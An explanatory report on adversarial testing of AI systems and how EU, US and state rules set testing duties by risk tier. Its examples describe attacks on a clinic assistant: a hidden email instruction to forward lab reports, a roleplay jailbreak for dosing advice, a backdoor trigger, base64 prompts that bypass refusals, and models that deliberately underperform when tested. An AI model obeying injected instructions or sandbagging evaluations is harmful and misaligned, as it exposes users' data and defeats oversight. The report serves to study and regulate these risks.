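# Adversarial robustness testing of AI systems: what is required at each risk tier and what each test shows

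## The attacks, the tests and the risk tiers

Adversarial robustness testing is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to learn how an attacker could make it fail. Ordinary testing measures how well a system does on typical inputs, while adversarial testing searches for the worst input an attacker could find or build. A system that does very well on average can do very badly on that input. Researchers had shown this for spam filters by 2004 and for image-recognising neural networks by 2013. Chatbots and agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending e-mail) have since made other kinds of attack possible.

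Governments and standards bodies now include such tests in their rules, and tend to ask for more of them where a failure could do more harm. They do this through risk tiers, which are classes of AI systems or models that each carry a set of duties. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority.

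The standard vocabulary for the attacks comes from AI 100-2, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies each attack by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guidance is voluntary. It covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data, but not break-ins to servers and platforms, which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover.

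### Where each attack enters

Suppose a hospital clinic uses an assistant that runs on a large language model. The assistant reads the clinic's email, answers patients' questions and books appointments. Patients attach scanned referral letters, and a small image classifier marks each letter urgent or routine. A software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the language model comes from another firm.

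Poisoning, the earliest attack, means tampering with training data, a pre-trained component or a retrieval store (the collection of documents that a system searches before it answers) so that the system later misbehaves. Suppose the software company trains the assistant further on two years of the clinic's old e-mail, and a dishonest employee has edited the archive so that an odd phrase always goes with the earliest free appointment. The finished assistant behaves normally until a message contains the phrase. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. The poison can also come from outside the hospital. Vassilev and colleagues note that some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the data itself, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace the content there. In a poisoning simulation,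 testers plant poison in a copy of the data, train a copy of the model on it, and see whether the trigger works and whether the provider's checks would have caught the poison.

The image classifier is open to evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a patient who wants to be seen sooner could add faint marks to a scanned letter so that the classifier returns "urgent", even though the receptionist still reads "routine". Researchers call the altered scan an adversarial example. An evasion test produces many such inputs and counts the errors. The test limits how far each input may differ from the original, because otherwise the tester could submit a different letter.

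In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, the clinic's assistant is instructed never to recommend doses of medicine, but a patient gets it to recommend one by asking it to play a doctor in a drama. In a jailbreak test, a person or a program takes the user's place and tries many such approaches.

Prompt injection plants instructions in a system's input to turn it against its intended use. The user can type the instructions in directly, in which case the attack overlaps with jailbreaking. In the indirect form, they arrive in a document, web page or message that the system reads. For example, the clinic might receive an e-mail about parking that contains, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the last ten laboratory reports to an outside address. A language model receives its instructions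 and data as a single run of text and often fails to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. The person harmed is often the system's own user, who may only have asked for a summary of the morning's mail. A planted message could even spread as a worm by making an e-mail assistant send similar messages to everyone in the address book. In a prompt-injection test, the testers control only the message. They give the assistant an ordinary job and check whether it also does the planted one.

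The assistant runs on servers and holds passwords for the mailbox and the booking system, so an attacker who can log in to these doesn't need any of the attacks above. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into the software, networks and accounts around a system, and AI products have the same security holes as other software. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft's AI red team found an AI video service running an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker might have been able to reach the service's internal resources with a specially made video file. A list of jailbreak prompts would have missed this weakness because it was outside the model.

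### The threat model

If the software company reports that its assistant withstood 98 per cent of attacks, the figure means little unless the company also gives the threat model. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and how many attempts the attacker can make.

The NIST taxonomy divides attackers' goals into availability (stopping the system from working), integrity (making it produce what the attacker wants), privacy (extracting data or details of the model) and, for generative systems only, misuse (getting round the owner's restrictions). A clinic will probably care far more about a leaked laboratory report than about a rude reply, but a test that counts each as one success doesn't show that difference.

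Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the model's architecture, parameters and training data, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between. White-box testing is meant to find the worst case, although most people who might attack the clinic start at the black-box end. Keeping a model secret is also weak protection, because attacks developed on a freely downloadable model can work on a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a known defence, as white-box. They also cite evidence that real attackers often don't use mathematics. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

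An attacker's access can matter more than their knowledge. The taxonomy distinguishes the ability to query a model from the ability to change the documents it reads, the data it learns from, or the model itself. Indirect prompt injection is easy to try because anyone who has the clinic's address can send text that the assistant will read. The e-mail backdoor is harder because an attacker has to gain access to the training data and later get the trigger into an incoming message.

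A test's result depends on the number of attempts, even if nothing else changes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Suppose testers put 100 forbidden requests to the assistant, 50 times each, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2 per cent. If those successes are spread across 60 different requests, the rate per request is 60 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the rate per request is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

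Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the threat model for jailbreaks a formal shape:

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the criterion of success, a function that returns 1 if a response is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it isn't. D is the distribution of harmful requests that matter, and C is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. Testers generally cannot apply s directly, so they rely on a judge, J, which may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. They also replace D with a finite list of requests. The attack success rate therefore only estimates how often attacks would succeed under s, and a poor judge makes that estimate unreliable. This is a practical concern for a hospital because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judge simple matters such as hate speech well but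 are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine, and in several operations they brought in human experts. Two rates are comparable only if the testers defined success the same way and worked under comparable conditions, which published studies often fail to ensure.

### Three activities that share a name

"Red teaming" began as a military term. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and the term has since broadened considerably in AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the practice, found the term's meaning unsettled, and warned that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".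 NIST's glossary defines it as a structured testing effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws. At least three quite different activities fit that definition.

One method is to run a fixed set of attack prompts. Testers send the same few hundred or few thousand prompts to each system and count the failures. The test is easy to repeat after every update, and its scores are easy to compare across models. It covers only the harms that the list's writers thought of, and a developer who has seen the list can train against it. The prompts also have to suit the system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, whose score may mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking. It adds that a success rate may not reproduce from one session to the next.

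An automated attack search typically uses an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target responds, the judge scores the response, and the attacker model revises the prompt based on the score, until an attack works or the budget runs out. The search produces a success rate for that budget and a set of working attacks that the provider can study. The results also depend on the instructions people give the attacker model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, kept the attacker model and the search method fixed and varied only the instructions. They adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, generated 100 attacks from each, and ran them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successes than moderately specific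 ones. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm with lower ones. Two companies could therefore run the same tool on the same model and report different rates, so a rate is hard to interpret without the instructions used to produce it.

The term red-team exercise properly belongs to the open-ended exercise, which is the closest to the military original. In it, people make an organised attempt, often with automated tools, to make a system fail in ways its owner has not listed in advance. The exercise produces findings, each of which ideally describes the weakness, the steps to reproduce it and the likely damage. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions, planted an injection that made the product write a script calling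 those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data. A fixed list of prompts is unlikely to contain such a sequence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also had testers play users with no hostile intent, such as a person in distress, because systems fail those people too. The testers need not be specialists. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public challenges in which ordinary people probe a system under controlled conditions, to widen what experts cover.

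A red-teaming exercise doesn't produce a score that a regulator could compare with another company's. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods. They found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions and that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. A rule that requires "red teaming" without further detail lets a provider run whichever version costs least.

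### What puts a system in a tier

Rule-makers have three bases for setting a tier, and they can combine them.

A tier by use depends on what the system is for. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the same language model poses much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The European Union classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly on this basis. Deployers can fairly easily tell what a system is used for, but the developer of a general-purpose model has more difficulty because customers may use it in ways the developer never planned.

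A capability tier depends on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. Larger models tend to know more about subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they also understand attacks that smaller models cannot follow. For example, an instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits, may get past a large model's refusals, while a small model cannot understand it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think testing the small model this way would probably waste resources. Basing tiers on capability is circular, because someone has to test the model to find its tier, and a weak test that fails to draw out an ability will place the model in too low a tier.

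Training compute avoids that problem, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (adjustable number) of the model and each token (word or piece of a word) of training text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training:

6 × (5.2 × 10^11) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 operations

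That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Compute is only a proxy for that risk, though. More compute usually brings more capability, but better training methods get the same capability from less, and compute does not indicate where people will use the model.

In the clinic's case, compute and capability depend on the firm that trained the language model, while use depends on the software company's product and the hospital's choices. If the hospital started letting the assistant rank emergency patients, a tier based on use could rise without any change to the model.

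### How duties grow with the tier

The simplest way to ask more of a higher tier is to require more kinds of test. A clinic's assistant might need only a fixed list of jailbreak prompts in a low tier, but also prompt-injection tests, a poisoning simulation and a penetration test in a higher one. This widens coverage but does nothing for areas that are still untested. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, cautions that red teaming and repairs leave a system "safer" in the areas the testers investigated, not safe in general.

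A rule can also keep the same list of tests but require a stronger attacker. Testers then get white-box access, knowledge of the safeguards (the measures meant to stop misuse or attack, such as refusal training or an input filter), more attempts or more weeks to test. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do. An assistant that passes every kind of test against a weak attacker may still be easy for a strong one to defeat, and adding tests without strengthening the attacker would not reveal this.

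The tester's independence can also increase. MITRE proposed requiring independent parties to red-team high-risk AI systems before US executive agencies acquire them, and again while the agencies use them. Microsoft's red team belongs to the company whose products it attacks, but it only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. An outside firm hired by the provider is more independent, and a tester appointed by a public authority is more independent still. However, a more independent tester may get less access. A provider may give its own staff the model's parameters but give an outsider only a chat window, so the outsider simulates a weaker attacker. A rule meant to increase both the tester's independence and the strength of the simulated attacker has to specify the tester's access as well as who the tester is.

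## What European Union law requires at each tier

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by use and general-purpose models by capability. It does not require testing against attack for most AI systems. High-risk systems must withstand attack, but the Act does not specify a test for this. It expressly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models.

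The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved several dates. The tiers now look like this:

| Tier | Duty to test against attack | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | None | |
| Limited risk (chatbots, generators of synthetic media) | None, only duties to inform | 2 August 2026 |
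| High-risk, sensitive uses (Annex III) | Resilience to attack and testing before release, with no named attack test | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products (Annex I) | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | None | |
| Model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, with records | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### Minimal and limited risk

Only high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Below that tier, providers of some systems must give the public information. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, gives chatbots as an example, because people may mistake them for humans, and adds that synthetic images, sound and text must be labeled.

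The clinic's assistant probably belongs in this tier as long as it only answers questions and books appointments. The software company could sell it without testing it against a single hostile e-mail and still comply with the Act. The EU's data protection law would still impose a general duty on the company to secure patients' records.

One exception applies across the tiers. Since 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools built for the purpose, as well as ordinary image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. According to a non-binding recital in the law's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art, "demonstrably" prevent the output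 or make it sufficiently unlikely, and account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. The ban does not specify a test, but a provider probably could not demonstrate any of this without trying to jailbreak its own product.

Testers also run a legal risk, since generating child abuse material is ordinarily a crime. Another recital refers to defences in national law that can cover red-teaming to check compliance, so a tester's legal position depends partly on the country.

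### High-risk systems

A system can enter this tier as a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or as a safety part of one. It can also enter by serving one of the uses in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The Omnibus narrowed the first route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety part, unless its failure would endanger people. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The tier's exact boundary is still under discussion. The law firm Paul Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification.

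Article 9, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets a general duty for providers to test a high-risk system before release, both to choose suitable risk measures and to check that it complies with the Act's other requirements. They must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Fixing the threshold first stops a provider from relaxing it after a bad result, but the provider still chooses it. The software company could decide in advance to accept a 5 per cent attack success rate, and could use the more favourable count, per attempt instead of per request.

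The requirement on attacks is in Article 15, also in the European Commission's edition. Under its fifth paragraph, a high-risk system must be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must fit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

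- poisoning of the training data;
- poisoning of pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples, or evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract data or details of the model;
- model flaws.

These are measures, and the paragraph does not mention a test for any of them. A provider with good grounds to think that poisoning is no realistic threat may take no measure against it. Read together, the two articles do seem to create a duty to test against attack, because the testing under Article 9 has to show compliance with Article 15. They leave open whether the provider must plant poison in a copy of its data, search for adversarial examples or hire people to break in. (Separate EU rules for banks are much more specific about penetration tests.)

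The list also does not name prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are among the clinic's worst problems. An e-mail with hidden instructions is arguably an input designed to make the model err, which the list does include, and Nolte and colleagues think jailbreaks fit the Act's notion of cybersecurity. But Article 15(5) refers to unauthorised third parties, and a patient who talks the assistant into recommending a dose is an authorised user.

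The duty to test can also pass to the deployer. Suppose the hospital starts to let the assistant rank emergency patients. Emergency triage is one of the uses in Annex III, and a deployer who changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. The hospital would then have to test a system that it did not build and may barely understand. Under the Omnibus, the software company would have to help by providing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious vendor has good reason to include that condition in its contract.

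A company that supplies a language model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement will largely determine whether the provider can run more than black-box tests.

### What the wording leaves open

Nolte and colleagues, who compared the Act's terms with those of machine-learning research, found three different wordings in Article 15. The general rule requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because a provider has more control over its own mistakes than over what attackers do. On that reading, the clinic's image classifier must cope with coffee stains as well as possible, but with deliberate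 marks only to an appropriate degree. The distinction would be hard to apply in a test, since the stain and the mark may trigger the same weakness.

Engineers call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the AI Act treats it as part of cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to cover accidents. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act uses "cybersecurity" for both accidents and attacks. A certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, so both definitions of "cybersecurity" can apply to the same product.

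Most research measures models, but the Act regulates whole systems. An excellent evasion score for the clinic's image classifier, for example, is not evidence that the mailbox is robust. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider has to assess each component and then combine the results, but they acknowledge that there is no settled method for combining them.

The Act also separates "AI-specific" vulnerabilities from others without defining the term. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the AI model is replaced with fixed rules written by a person. If the weakness would disappear, it is AI-specific. The prompt injection would disappear, but the outdated video tool that Microsoft's testers found would remain, so a penetration test would be the right way to look for it. This is a useful rule of thumb, although in practice an attack may need both kinds of weakness.

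Even with a clear object, the choice of metric can hide a failure. Researchers often express robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and attacked inputs. Suppose the clinic tests its classifier on 1,000 letters, 50 of them urgent, and the classifier gets all of them right. An attacker then alters the scans so that 40 urgent letters come out as routine:

accuracy under attack = 960 / 1,000 = 96%

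urgent letters still found = 10 / 50 = 20%

A provider could truthfully report a loss of four percentage points. Nolte and colleagues call for research on "robustness hacking", which they compare to choosing fairness metrics selectively.

They also identify other unclear terms. The Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's "lifecycle" but doesn't define "consistent" or "lifecycle". "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. They argue throughout that technical standards and Commission guidelines should supply the definitions, but neither existed in 2025.

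### The draft standard on attacks

European product laws commonly set a goal and leave the technical details to standards. A provider does not have to follow a standard, but if it follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. The Commission originally wanted the standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025.

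The European standard on attacks against AI systems is late. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft, *prEN 18282*, for formal comment on 7 May 2026. Their mid-2026 catalogue entry gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply. The entry also lists the draft as not yet harmonised, so following it brings no presumption of compliance. According to the draft's cover, the text may change without notice.

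The draft aims directly at the gap in Article 15(5). Clause 10 takes the article's five kinds of attack and weakness one by one, and has headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each. Clause 11 turns to tests. According to the published contents list, it covers:

- events in the life cycle that trigger testing;
- poisoning resistance testing;
- adversarial testing, including the choice of relevant attacks, the test's design and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge;
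- confidentiality testing;
- testing for exploitation of the model or algorithm;
- composite and red-team testing;
- acceptance criteria.

If the final text keeps these headings, providers will for the first time have an EU document that matches kinds of attack to kinds of test. The heading on attackers' knowledge matters most for comparing results. The acceptance criteria could matter even more, but the draft appears to give them little space. Clause 11 covers only pages 36 to 39, and the criteria share the last page with other headings, which leaves little room for numerical pass marks for hiring tools, medical devices and border checks. Providers will probably still set their own pass marks, perhaps with instructions on how to justify them.

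The opening pages, which CEN-CENELEC has also made public, settle a few of the points that Nolte and colleagues raised. They define a model flaw as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. They also define direct and indirect prompt injection, and extend the definition of data poisoning to material that a system retrieves while running. But they define an adversarial example by its "small perturbation", which fits an altered scan better than persuasive text.

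prEN 18282 does not cover the ordinary security of servers and networks, so a provider could follow it fully without commissioning a penetration test of the machines that the assistant runs on. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. According to the introduction, no set of measures can guarantee safety against all attacks.

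A high-risk system can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by meeting the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital parts. The Act sets this rule and the Omnibus repeats it. The system counts as compliant only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. It is not yet clear how much AI-specific testing the authorities will expect to support such a declaration.

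### When the high-risk duties begin, and who checks

The duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to its recitals, the reasons were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

A system that reaches the market before its postponed compliance date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones without meeting Article 15. This may not matter much for most software, because vendors update it constantly and a significant change ends the exemption. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave a design unchanged, even though attackers will keep changing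 their methods. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

Once the duties apply, few outsiders will look at the tests before release. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, and other providers judge their own compliance. Makers of regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. If that law lets them skip the outside assessor by applying harmonised standards, they can do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The page or so of acceptance criteria therefore matters a lot, because for many systems only the provider will have decided before release whether the test was hard enough.

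### General-purpose models and Article 55

Nolte and colleagues note that general-purpose models without systemic risk are exempt from the Act's robustness and cybersecurity obligations, so the Act does not require their providers to test them against attack. If such a model is part of a high-risk system, the system's provider has to make up for any testing the model's provider did not do.

The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, using their own staff, outsiders or both. It also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues considered whether "adequate" sets a lower standard than "appropriate", the word used in Article 15. They found that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use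 one word for both, which suggests that it doesn't. They also found that these models must be protected only against attacks, and not against accidents such as noisy data, which the rules for high-risk systems do cover.

The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, stresses that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. When negotiators reached their deal in May, the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions reported that this date had not changed.

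Article 55 mentions adversarial testing but does not describe it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does, as part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in 2025. A provider may rely on the code to show compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

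The chairs of the drafting group wrote the code for a small number of companies, assuming that 5 to 15 would fall under Article 55. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better one so that the duties continue to apply only to frontier models. The testing the code asks for would be a heavy burden on a company whose model is three years behind the best.

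### Tiers within the top tier

Companies that sign the code must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company describes in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier, and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

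The EU decides who is in the top tier, and the company sets the thresholds within it. Because tests may fail to reveal an ability and attackers may get around safeguards, the code calls for a safety margin around those thresholds, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Because so much depends on measured capability, the code has detailed rules on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Testers must at least match the elicitation skill of the misuse actors in the company's risk scenario, and the tools and software that the model is likely to have in use. If the scenario is a well-funded laboratory trying to build a pathogen, testing by a few volunteers with a chat window is not enough. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. However, the company writes the scenario, so it can lower the skill required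 of testers by assuming unskilled misuse actors, although the separate requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques limits how far it can do this.

Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test separately how well its safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model a little further so that it stops refusing. The more the company's case depends on a safeguard, the more effort it must put into testing it. For example, a company that concedes its model knows enough to help build a weapon, but argues that a filter blocks the answers, must attack its filter much harder than a company that argues its model knows too little to help. Both must consider whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already got round them, and how likely they are to weaken later. The safeguards must be "sufficiently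 robust", a standard no more exact than anything in Article 15.

A fixed list of prompts is not enough to satisfy the code, because Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The measure mentions red-teaming only as an example of a method, along with question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. A company that ran no adversarial tests would still breach Article 55.

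The code is unusually specific about testers' qualifications and resources. They need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They get enough computing power to repeat runs and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal signals and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That is twice as long as the longest engagement in the survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, but the 20 days also have to cover designing the tests and analysing the results.

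### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators to evaluate the model in addition to the company's own tests, with two exemptions. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and they must have the same standard of access, time and information.

The first exemption applies when the company looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot appoint any. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company could abuse this exemption by making the job unattractive, but it must explain its use of the exemption to the AI Office in its model report.

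The second covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference in its safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This spares companies from repeating a month of tests on every minor variant. However, a model that went on sale before the code appeared can also serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some reference models may therefore never have been tested by an outside evaluator under these rules. Fewer new models should qualify through these older references over time, since the newest flagship models will usually outscore anything from before the code.

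After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. They also may not retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators for their tests or for publishing findings. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, endanger public safety, misuse confidential user data or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days except in unusual cases. The protection covers evaluators to whom the company has given access, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account may not be able to invoke it.

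Companies must give the AI Office a model report containing all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. They publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to manage the risks. A company must normally update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It must also update a model's report whenever a change undermines the case for the model's safety.

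### Attacks on the company itself

A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, so the code also covers the security of the company's networks and buildings. Appendix 4.5 calls for frequent red-teaming of network and physical access, rewards for members of the public who find security holes, and independent security reviews where the company lacks the expertise. Most of these items are qualified by "as appropriate". Apart from the rewards, they are close to classic penetration testing.

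Here, unlike elsewhere, the code describes an attacker in numbers. The company's defences must aim to stop, among others, a private group comparable to about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A red team can plan an exercise around that description, and an outsider can judge whether the exercise was strong enough. The code gives no comparable description of the people who might jailbreak the finished model.

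A company does not have to meet the security duties for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because they would protect little.

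## What other governments, standards bodies and developers require

Rules on testing can be compared by what puts a system in a tier, which tests they name, who has to run them, and what counts as a pass. In the United States, developers of the largest models mostly choose their own tests and pass marks, and state laws then hold them to those choices. China's national standard sets the number of test questions and the minimum scores. A European technical standard requires security testing of every AI system before release but gives almost no detail about the tests.

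### Federal rules in the United States

No general US federal rule requires a developer to attack its own model. In 2023, seven companies promised the White House to carry out internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

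President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department how the model had performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. The order did not set a result that would block a release, so a company could comply by reporting that its model had done badly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as defunct.

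Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a narrower framework for measuring whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, ideally before their wide release. Companies can decline to take part. A high score means that the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the framework does not measure robustness, or how hard it is for a user to get past the model's refusals.

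The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, does concern safeguards. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
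- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

To decide whether a control works, an auditor would probably need to attack it or at least see the results of someone else's attack. This isn't explicit in the accord, which creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

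Each company has agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it sets the standards for the controls being audited. There is no deadline for completing the audit.

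### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose framework and audit duties start in 2028.

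All three laws set the tier by training compute and revenue. They cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the 520-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, at about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, would be in the EU's top tier but outside all three state laws. Later training counts towards the total. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning afterwards has crossed the line:

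8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, though it does indicate which developers can afford to comply. A start-up with an equally capable model would have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

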